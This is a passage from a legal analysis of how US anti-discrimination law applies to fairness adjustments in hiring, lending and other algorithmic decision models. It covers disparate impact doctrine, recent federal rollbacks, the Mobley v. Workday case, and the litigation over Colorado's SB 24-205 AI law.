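On these figures, the city could attribute at most the remaining 0.04 to its officials. It would also need other evidence, such as testimony or emails, because the study may have missed a real difference in quality. Assuming scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, adding 0.04 to the score of every firm from B would raise B's contracts from 60 to about 74, short of the 96 needed for parity. The impact ratio would rise from 0.50 to about 0.67, still under four-fifths.

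So the defense justifies 14 of the 36 places that parity would move. Some of the other 22 may reflect discrimination by banks or other customers that kept firms from B small. Ho and Xiang concede that their approach can leave such harm uncorrected, and that an agency would struggle to claim responsibility for bias in training data it got from a private company. The city could go further only if it showed that it had been a passive participant in that discrimination.

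A city that can measure the discrimination this precisely may not need a racial correction. If two officials gave most of the unfair ratings, the city could delete their ratings for every firm and retrain the model. *Croson* faulted Richmond for not considering race-neutral remedies, so a court would ask why the city hadn't done this. The racial correction is most useful when the city knows the average size of the bias but can't tell which ratings were wrong.

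The study also exposes the city to lawsuits, because rejected firms from B could use it as evidence that officials broke the law.

### What survives *Students for Fair Admissions*

In *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Supreme Court ended the use of diversity to justify racial preferences in ordinary university admissions, but it still recognized an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Ho and Xiang's 2020 proposal fits this exception better than most fairness methods do. Lower courts have since read the exception narrowly. In *Ultima Services* (2023), a federal court in Tennessee barred a small business program from presuming that members of certain racial groups were disadvantaged, because the government had not tied the presumption to specific past discrimination.

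*Weber* and *Johnson* still bind lower courts in cases involving private employers. *Students for Fair Admissions* didn't interpret Title VII, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Decades-Old Affirmative Action Guidance* notes that the two precedents stand unless the Supreme Court revisits them.

Davis (2024), in *DEI Hard*, argues that a plan could fix all but one of the Court's objections to the universities' programs. It could use more precise racial categories, set concrete goals that psychologists could test, and end once it met them. The remaining objection is that a preference for one applicant always comes at another's expense. A developer who gives λ an end date and a measurable target would still face that objection.

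Federal agencies have gone much further than the courts. In March 2025 the EEOC stated in *What You Should Know About DEI-Related Discrimination at Work* that Title VII has no exception for an employer's interest in diversity. In July 2025 the Attorney General sent federal agencies guidance for organizations that receive federal money, warning that neutral criteria are unlawful if an organization chooses them as proxies to favor people by race or sex. That description could cover a model that learned to reward long hair because its developer penalized the gap in outcomes between men and women.

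On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's 1979 affirmative action guidelines unconstitutional. The EEOC voted to rescind them on June 29, saying that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). Employers could previously defend themselves by showing that they had followed the guidelines in good faith, but that defense doesn't cover anything they do after the rescission.

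Losing the guidelines may matter little in practice. According to DirectEmployers (2026), the EEOC could not find any court decision in which they had protected an employer. The agency also declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law, and left that question to the Justice Department. The department's opinion doesn't bind courts, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. An employer with a careful plan could therefore face a federal investigation and still win in court.

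A defense based on *Weber* could fail in the Supreme Court. *Weber* relied on the purpose of Title VII over the plain meaning of its words, and the current justices put much more weight on text, as they did in *Ames*. A majority might well overrule *Weber* or confine it to employers with a history of segregation, but lower courts must follow it unless that happens.

The Supreme Court may soon make these defenses matter to more developers. In October, it took up a challenge to middle school admissions by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The lower courts had dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether people who claim that a race-neutral policy targeted their group must show that it harmed the group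 disproportionately. If the parents win, it will be easier to challenge a public agency that trains a model toward a racial target, even when the favored and disfavored groups have equal selection rates.

### Contracts outside employment

Section 1981, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It applies to private companies, doesn't require a complaint to the EEOC first, and has no cap on damages. It also covers business relationships that Title VII does not, such as those with suppliers or grant recipients chosen by a model.

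Fearless Fund, an investment firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that gave $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. A group opposed to racial preferences sued. In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to order the contest halted while the case continued. It found that the contest was a contract, that it probably violated section 1981, and that the First Amendment probably didn't protect it. The case settled a few months later, and the fund closed the contest.

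The fund argued that its contest was a lawful remedy of the kind approved in *Johnson*. The court replied that the contest failed even if that defense was available, because it absolutely barred everyone who wasn't Black. A parity penalty is easier to defend because it doesn't bar anyone, but the ruling doesn't show that the defense would succeed. The ruling also binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

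### Special purpose credit programs

Lending law once gave the clearest permission to use race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, but it does not count turning people away from a special purpose credit program as discrimination. For-profit lenders can run these programs to "meet special social needs" under standards that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets.

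Under the old standards, a lender could limit a credit program to applicants who shared a characteristic such as race. It first had to write a plan identifying a group of people who probably would not get credit otherwise, or would get it on worse terms. For example, a bank could have offered a second review to minority applicants who narrowly missed its usual cutoff. A parity penalty in the bank's general lending model would not have qualified as easily, because the exception was for a defined program with its own written eligibility rules.

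CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars banks and other for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs. They can still use age, religion or marital status, but must show that, without the program, each borrower would not have received credit because of that characteristic. The new restrictions don't apply to programs run by nonprofits or governments, although governments must still satisfy the Constitution.

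A bank might try to keep its program by replacing race with a neutral criterion, such as being the first in a family to buy a home. The CFPB's official commentary says that the Act still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies if the lender designed or applied them to favor people based on a protected characteristic. On its face, this prohibition would also cover a lender that uses racial data only in training and lets the optimizer find the proxies.

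Unlike the Justice Department's opinion on hiring, this rule is binding, and lenders have had to follow it since July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations have sued to overturn it. One of them, SolasAI, sells software for finding fairer models. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will be filing arguments until January 12, 2027.

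## When does the law require attention to group outcomes?

If the employer in the hiring example keeps its first model, the woman from A who scored 0.64 gets the job, but the 340 people in B who were turned down may have a complaint instead. Disparate impact law lets them challenge a model that selects their group at half the other group's rate, even if the employer did not consider group membership. The employer can therefore be sued over the same 36 places whether it leaves them with A or moves them to B.

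### From *Griggs* to section 703(k)

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, only in its labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in every other department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. In North Carolina, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule did the same jobs well without one.

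In *Griggs*, the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrated connection to the job is unlawful, even if the employer meant well. The Court also wrote that Title VII forbids "discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority", so employers have had to comply with both rules since.

The Court made these cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries. An employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress reversed this in 1991 by adding section 703(k) to Title VII, which makes the employer prove that its practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

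That could be difficult for the employer in the hiring example. Suppose it trained its model the way pymetrics did, on the game results of current employees and of random people. The model's accuracy would then show that it can distinguish employees from random people, but not that people with higher scores do better work. A study that compared new hires' scores with their later performance would be much better evidence.

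If the employer proves its case, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer "refuses to adopt". The statute doesn't specify how good the alternative must be. It refers courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, when the test was whether an alternative would also serve the employer's legitimate interests. Courts have generally still asked for an alternative that is about as effective as the employer's practice. It is also unclear whether an employer can refuse an alternative that nobody has shown it, and applicants can hardly build a rival model without the employer's data.

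### The warning about quotas

The Court extended disparate impact to housing in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), by five votes to four, but with conditions meant to stop defendants from resorting to quotas. A Texas agency that distributed tax credits for low-income housing had approved 49.7 percent of proposed units in areas with almost no white residents, compared with 37.4 percent in areas that were almost entirely white. A nonprofit that helped Black families move to the Dallas suburbs argued that this kept the city segregated.

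The U.S. Supreme Court, in a majority opinion by Justice Kennedy, accepted that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But under what the Court called a "robust causality requirement", a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that caused the disparity. Defendants must also have room to explain the valid interests their policies serve. Without such limits, Kennedy reasoned, an agency might fill racial quotas to avoid being sued, which would raise serious constitutional questions. When a court does find a violation, its order should concentrate on removing the offending practice by race-neutral means.

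According to the Texas Attorney General, the trial court applied this requirement a year later and dismissed the claim because the nonprofit had not proved that any particular policy caused the disparity.

People harmed by a model may find causation easier to prove than the nonprofit did, because an expert can rerun the model with one feature removed, which isn't possible with several years of officials' decisions. Causation is harder to prove when recruiters see the model's scores and then make their own hiring choices.

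Kennedy also wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a city's problems. That helps a developer who measures a model's racial gap, but it gives little guidance on what the developer may do after finding one.

### Could disparate impact law be unconstitutional?

In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia agreed that New Haven had broken Title VII but thought the Court was only postponing the harder question of whether disparate impact law is constitutional. If the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, he argued, it must also forbid laws that make private employers do so. He wrote that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to look at racial results and then make decisions based on them.

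Scalia considered one defense of disparate-impact law, that it is a way to expose intentional discrimination that employers have hidden. He doubted this defense would work because an employer can lose even if the court believes the employer acted in good faith.

Reva Siegel, a constitutional scholar, replied in *Race-Conscious but Race-Neutral* (2015). She argued that the Court had long distinguished between classifying individuals by race and pursuing equal opportunity through measures that apply to everyone alike. Disparate impact law has a race-conscious purpose, but the changes it requires of employers are usually neutral, such as dropping a diploma requirement unrelated to the work. Dropping Duke Power's diploma requirement also benefits white applicants without diplomas.

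Siegel's reply fits *Griggs* very well, but it fits less well when an employer is unsure whether it could prove business necessity. A proper validation study takes time and money and might fail, whereas equalizing the selection rates makes a lawsuit over impact very unlikely. Scalia's argument works better as a point about this incentive than as a description of what the law requires, because an employer with a well-validated model may keep its disparity.

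Her argument also relied heavily on Kennedy, who left the Court in 2018. The current majority has been much more suspicious of racial goals, most recently in *Callais*, but it has not ruled on whether disparate impact liability is constitutional. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, now sides with Scalia. It wrote in August that where disparate impact rules lead to racial balancing, "the law seems to both forbid and require the same conduct."

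### Equally accurate models with different gaps

An employer might avoid this problem if it could shrink the gap without losing accuracy, and with machine learning it often can. Suppose the employer trains a second model on the same data, with a different random starting point. Both models select the same 190 strong applicants, 140 from A and 50 from B, and differ only in whom they select for the last 50 places.

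| | Last 50 places, A and B | Good hires among the 50 | All 240 places, A and B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40 and 10 | 30 | 180 and 60 | 0.50 |
| Second model | 20 and 30 | 30 | 160 and 80 | 0.75 |

The models make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and Kim relies on it to argue that nobody is entitled to the first version of a model.

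In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that employers, lenders and landlords should have a duty to make a reasonable search for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, which they say "almost always exists". In their view, a company can't call its model "necessary" at the second step of a disparate impact case if it could have found such a model with reasonable effort.

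This would help applicants considerably, because the company has the data and the engineers. But it stretches section 703(k), which puts alternatives in a separate step and makes applicants prove them. Black and colleagues answer that courts and regulators have many times considered alternatives when deciding whether a practice was justified. That is a fair account of the history, but a court that reads statutes closely might still leave the burden of proof on applicants.

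### How long should a developer search?

The simplest way to search is to train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. Suppose the impact ratios of equally accurate models follow a bell curve with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The best ratio the employer can expect depends on how many it trains:

| Models trained | Expected best impact ratio |
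|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 |

The first nine extra models improve the expected ratio by 0.12, but the last 900 improve it by only 0.06. An applicant could always say that the employer should have trained one more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a company keeps training models as long as the likely reduction in disparity justifies training another. The paper's procedure uses the models trained so far to put an upper limit on how much training more models would probably reduce the disparity. The company could then show a court that it stopped for a good reason. Someone still has to make the non-statistical judgment of how much improvement justifies another round of training.

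Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search more directly. They start with a lender's existing model, *w*₀, and have an optimizer look for the simple scoring formula *w* with the smallest gap that makes no more mistakes of either kind:

$$\min_w\ \left|\mathrm{FNR}_A(w)-\mathrm{FNR}_B(w)\right|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FNR}(w)\le\mathrm{FNR}(w_0),\ \ \mathrm{FPR}(w)\le\mathrm{FPR}(w_0)$$

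The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would repay a loan but whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would default but whom it approves. If the optimizer finds a better formula, a plaintiff can present it in court. If no better formula exists, the method can prove that, which random retraining can't do. This proof covers only linear formulas and the lender's data, so a more complicated model might still do better. Gillis and colleagues tried the method on consumer finance data and found that ordinary models can produce disparities that lenders could have avoided without losing performance.

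Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why even the definition is hard to settle. Once it is known which applicants did well, it is nearly always possible to write a rule that would have been just as accurate with a smaller gap between groups, but that rule may be useless for next year's applicants. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the definition can't be purely numerical and has to include some standard of reasonableness. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 models has a similar problem, because some of that model's advantage will be luck, so it is worth testing it again on records that weren't used to choose it.

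Laufer and colleagues also prove some limits. In the version of the hiring example where half of A and a quarter of B could do the job, a perfect model that passed every capable person and nobody else would have an impact ratio of 0.5. Any model with a smaller gap would have to make mistakes. Finding the lowest possible disparity at a given level of performance is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method can always do it quickly as the problem grows. Companies still don't have much of an excuse for not searching, because the researchers also show that simple searches that need little computation often find models with noticeably smaller gaps. They also caution that a model can satisfy a lender's business needs and reduce the disparity but leave borrowers worse off, including those from the disadvantaged group. For instance, a lender may be able to profit from loans that its customers struggle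 to repay.

Disputes can depend on what counts as equal performance. The online lender Upstart agreed to have a law firm, Relman Colfax, review its lending model for fairness. When the review ended in 2024, the two sides still disagreed about whether an alternative model with smaller disparities was accurate enough that Upstart should adopt it.

### Is picking the fairer model disparate treatment?

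Suppose the employer hasn't used either model yet and, after looking at group totals, picks the second because its ratio is 0.75. Twenty people in A lose places they would have had under the first model.

The employer's best answer is section 703(k) itself, which makes it unlawful in some circumstances to refuse an alternative with a smaller disparity. Congress therefore can't have meant that adopting such an alternative is always disparate treatment. *Ricci* also left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. If the two models are equally accurate, nobody in A can say that the employer passed over better applicants overall.

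This answer doesn't clearly protect an employer who accepts a drop in accuracy to get a better ratio, because Congress required an alternative only after applicants have shown a disparity and proved that the alternative would serve the employer's needs. It also wouldn't help if the Supreme Court eventually accepts Scalia's argument, because a statute can't authorize what the Constitution forbids. A public employer would also have to explain why its choice of the second model wasn't made "because of" the model's effect on A, the test from *Feeney*.

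The way a developer searches probably matters too. If the employer trains 1,000 models without group data and compares their gaps at the end, group data affects only the last choice. The method of Gillis and colleagues uses each person's group to set the weights in the formula, so it looks much more like the parity penalty, but it doesn't reduce the gap when doing so would make overall performance worse. Under the current cases, training many models and comparing them may well be legally safer, though it would be odd if the law made an employer prefer the less thorough search.

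### The federal retreat

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, adopted much of Scalia's reasoning. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) quotes the order's policy of ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can tell agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability and to withdraw their own regulations, and they have mostly done so.

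| Field | Federal change | Status | Can private plaintiffs still sue over impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Title VII) | EEOC plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines | Agency projected final action for November 2026 | Yes, under section 703(k) |
| Housing (Fair Housing Act) | HUD proposed removing its rule in January 2026 | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Yes, under *Inclusive Communities* |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | CFPB removed its "effects test" | In force since July 21, 2026; two lawsuits pending | Disputed |
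| Programs with federal money (Title VI) | Justice, Education and Health departments repealed their rules; HUD proposed to | Final, except at HUD | No |

The change matters most under Title VI. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under that law only for intentional discrimination, so only federal agencies could enforce the disparate impact rules. The Justice Department repealed its own rule in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July 2026, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar repeal by the Department of Health and Human Services. Nobody can now use those Title VI rules to make a federally funded hospital justify the racial gap that results when it picks patients for extra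 care with a model that predicts spending instead of illness.

The law on credit is less settled. From 1977, the CFPB's regulation and its predecessors stated that Congress had intended an effects test, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The new version says the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided whether it does, so a borrower could still argue that the Act covers disparate impact despite the new regulation. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices lenders, stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC,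 like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

### States and private plaintiffs

The federal retreat doesn't bind the states, and many have their own disparate impact laws. Even Texas has one for employment in its labor code. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in employment, lending, housing, education and health care (Smith, 2026).

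Some newer rules mention automated tools directly. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an annual bias audit of certain hiring tools and publish the impact ratios, but it sets no required ratio. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim. Colorado went further and tried to regulate developers.

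The largest private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023 after employers that used Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims go ahead, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The agent theory matters to developers because Title VII mostly covers employers, and Workday doesn't employ the people its software helps to reject. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, based on the location of Workday's headquarters (Law360).

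More than 15,000 people have joined the age part of the case. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class treatment for the race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's argument that it is only "a software vendor", and that the challenged features came from two companies, used different training data and worked differently for each customer. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

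These arguments are partly about what to count together, since the proposed classes cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers. As with the pymetrics data, pooling could hide a problem in particular positions as easily as exaggerate one. If Lin agrees with Workday, individual applicants could still sue, but few could afford the statistical work needed to challenge a single rejection.

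### Claims from both directions

New Haven was sued for throwing out the results of a firefighter promotion exam, and then for using them. After the white firefighters won the first case, *Ricci*, the city used the results. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, then sued for disparate impact. He had the highest oral score among the candidates for lieutenant but finished 24th because the written part carried more weight. The *Ricci* majority had tried to prevent such a suit by saying that the city could defend itself on the ground that throwing out the results would have been disparate treatment. In 2011 the Second Circuit let Briscoe's suit proceed anyway because he had not been a party to *Ricci*.

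Lenders in New Jersey say they are in the same position. The state adopted a broad disparate impact rule in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block it. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument leaves out that a lender might be able to justify the disparity or find an equally good model with a smaller one. But neither is certain to work, and a national lender now has a federal regulator that says disparate impact doesn't count and a state regulator that says it does.

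The employer in the hiring example could face these claims:

| Employer's choice | Jobs for A and B | Likely claims |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 180 and 60 | Disparate impact, from B |
| Choose the equally accurate second model before using either | 160 and 80 | Disparate impact, from B; a weaker disparate treatment claim, from A |
| Use separate cutoffs | 144 and 96 | Disparate treatment, from A |

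The second model is probably the employer's best choice, but either group could still sue. Its ratio of 0.75 is still below four-fifths, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. To defend against a claim by B, the employer would want a study showing that the scores predict performance and a record of the other models it tried. To defend against a claim by A, it would want proof that the second model was as accurate as the first. The record of other models would help with both claims, but A's lawyers could also use it to see when the employer looked at the group totals and what it did next.

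## Can a state require developers to prevent unequal outcomes?

The 340 people in B whom the employer turned down can bring a disparate impact claim only after the employer has used its model on them. In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, which would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems before it happened. The Justice Department argued in court that the law would force companies to discriminate, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect. No court has ruled on the department's argument.

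### What SB 24-205 required

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) to use "reasonable care" to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of one of 12 listed characteristics, including race and sex, or any other that state or federal law protects.

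The definition excluded a company's own testing to find and reduce discrimination. It also excluded using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Most of the detailed duties concerned testing and paperwork. Developers had to tell deployers what kind of data they had trained on, how they had tested for discrimination and what they had done to reduce it. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system every year, give people reasons for decisions that went against them, and let them appeal. A company that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. The law did not set an impact ratio or any other numerical target.

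Only the attorney general could enforce the law. The law presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it carried out the listed duties. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing while following a recognized risk management framework. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law with "reservations", and in August 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser called it "really problematic". The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026.

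### The federal challenge

President Trump criticized the Colorado law in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) quotes the order's warning that the law might make AI models "produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The second phrase comes from the statute, but the order leaves out the word before it, "unlawful". The warning is fair for a model that already judges both groups equally well, but correcting a model that underrates one group makes its results more accurate.

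The order also created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and required the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome ones by March 11, 2026. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the list had not appeared by late April.

xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. It made six constitutional claims, including one that the law dictated what Grok could say. Its equal protection claim focuses on the diversity exemption. A company could build a "truth-seeking" model and bear the cost and legal risk of complying, xAI argues, or build one solely to increase diversity and escape liability.

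On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado did not object, and the judge agreed the same day. The department made two claims, both under the Equal Protection Clause:

- **Compelled discrimination.** Companies would be liable for statistical disparities, so they would have to adjust their models by race and sex to remove them. When places are limited, helping one group this way means discriminating against another.
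- **Authorized discrimination.** The diversity exemption permits companies to treat people differently by race and sex without the justification that the Constitution requires.

### Does reasonable care mean equal numbers?

The compelled discrimination claim depends on how a company would have had to comply. In its complaint, the department predicted that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

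The word "unlawful" is the best answer to this. An unequal result is not unlawful by itself, because an employer can justify it. Colorado's definition also protected members of every group, including the woman from A who scored 0.64. Assuming that "unlawful" referred to rules like those in Title VII, the employer in the hiring example would have been in this position:

| Employer's choice | Impact ratio | Algorithmic discrimination under SB 24-205? |
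|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model, with proof that its scores predict performance and that no equally good model has a smaller gap | 0.50 | No |
| Keep the first model without such proof | 0.50 | Probably, against B |
| Choose the equally accurate second model before using either, with proof that its scores predict performance | 0.75 | Probably not |
| Use separate cutoffs | 1.00 | Yes, against A |

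So an employer with a ratio of 0.50 could comply, while one that equalized the rates could break the law. The Colorado General Assembly also provided that nothing in the law restricted a company's ability to comply with federal law. If Title VII forbids separate cutoffs, SB 24-205 probably could not have required them. xAI cites the same provision in its complaint, but to argue that Colorado already had enough discrimination law.

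In the definition, "unlawful" more naturally describes both "treatment" and "impact", though an opponent could argue that it describes only "treatment", which would make any unequal impact algorithmic discrimination. Opponents could more fairly criticize the definition for not identifying which law makes an impact unlawful. For example, a lender would have needed to know whether Colorado's own rules covered disparate impact, since the federal regulator now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not.

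For a chatbot like Grok, reasonable care could have started with testing whether it assesses the same résumé differently when only the name changes, as audits have found many language models do. This test doesn't involve group totals. Training the model to ignore the name makes it treat individuals alike, which the Justice Department presumably has no reason to oppose. A developer could also have used better training examples, dropped an irrelevant feature or searched for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups.

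The department's argument about incentives is stronger. As it notes in its complaint, companies would have had to act on risks before any court had found a violation. A developer would also have had to report itself if its system was "reasonably likely" to have caused algorithmic discrimination. A cautious company might well have decided that equalizing outcomes across groups was cheaper than defending a disparity. xAI makes a milder version of this argument, that developers "may incidentally overcorrect", and asks how a company would know when it had done enough.

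But Title VII already creates this incentive, and in some ways a stronger one. Rejected applicants can sue under it themselves, and an employer gets no presumption in its favor for completing an impact assessment. If SB 24-205 compelled discrimination, it is hard to explain why the disparate impact part of Title VII does not. The department accepted this implication in June, when its Office of Legal Counsel challenged disparate impact liability under Title VII as well.

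A court could still strike down a state law without affecting Title VII. xAI quotes a passage from *Croson*, the case about Richmond's construction contracts, that says states do not have all of Congress's power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. It also points out that Colorado's legislators made no findings about discrimination by AI systems. The lack of findings would matter a great deal if the law classified people by race, because strict scrutiny would then require evidence, but much less if the law only required companies to avoid discrimination that was already illegal.

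Colorado has not presented its position in court. Weiser's response to the complaint was due on June 12, but the court suspended the deadline before then. No brief from a civil rights group appears on the docket.

### When a state's rule leads a company to discriminate

The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, and xAI is a private company. If an employer used a version of Grok that marked down applicants from A, those applicants would ordinarily sue the employer under Title VII.

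That doesn't defeat the department's claim, because the claim is against a state official and challenges a state law. In *Peterson v. City of Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court overturned the trespass convictions of Black protesters whom a store had refused to serve at its lunch counter. A city ordinance required restaurants to segregate, and the Court reasoned that the city had thereby removed the store's choice. A state law that ordered developers to use separate cutoffs by race would be unconstitutional for the same reason.

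A court can strike down a rule that pressures employers to make decisions by race, even if the rule doesn't order them to. The Federal Communications Commission once required radio stations to compare the share of minorities on their staff with the share in the local labor force, and looked more closely at stations that fell well short. In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and struck the rules down because they pushed stations to hire by race, even though they set no quota.

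This is probably the department's most useful precedent, but SB 24-205 did not give developers a number to compare themselves with, as the commission's rules did for stations. Weiser could have supplied one, since the law let him write rules on what counted as reasonable care, but he had not adopted final rules by late April 2026. If he had made a ratio of four-fifths the test, the law would have closely resembled the radio rules.

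### What the diversity exemption covered

Both complaints treat the exemption as permission to discriminate in favor of some groups. xAI writes that a company that engages in "balancing" to increase diversity would fall outside the law's definition. The exemption is narrower, because it covers only "expanding" a pool. Suppose the employer used a model to decide where to advertise, and 200 more people from B applied. The exemption would cover the advertising but not separate cutoffs for choosing among the applicants.

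The text is less clear for other businesses. A bank's "customer pool" could mean everyone who might apply for a loan or everyone who gets one. Under the second meaning, a bank could expand the pool by approving more loans to one group, and the exemption would then cover the lending decision itself.

The exemption applied only to Colorado's new duties, so a practice that violated Title VII would have remained illegal. The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that a state is normally responsible for a private company's choice only if the state coerces or significantly encourages that choice. Declining to add a new penalty looks more like tolerance than encouragement. xAI argues that an escape from costly duties is a reward. This argument has some merit because the state offered the exemption specifically for increasing diversity. Still, a court that agreed with xAI could have struck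 down only the exemption.

### The agreed pause

Accounts differ about what the court did next. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a pause after a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser.

The order supports the second account. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the parties' joint request because a pause would save them the cost of litigating and would not harm anyone else. He did not discuss whether any claim was likely to succeed, which a judge would normally consider before restraining a state official against the state's wishes.

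The pause is still binding. Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has not yet requested one. The order doesn't mention any particular company, so it appears to protect all of them, although Cooper and colleagues describe the pause as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

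The only later entry on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, updated on November 16, 2026, is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI has not amended its complaint or asked for an injunction, and no judge has ruled on the merits.

### What the replacement law kept

Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

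| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | No |
| Risk management program and yearly assessment | Yes | No |
| Developer tells deployers about training data and known limits | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to people affected and an explanation of bad outcomes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to correct data and get human review | Yes, with review if technically feasible | Yes, with review if "commercially reasonable" |
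| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after giving 60 days to fix a violation |

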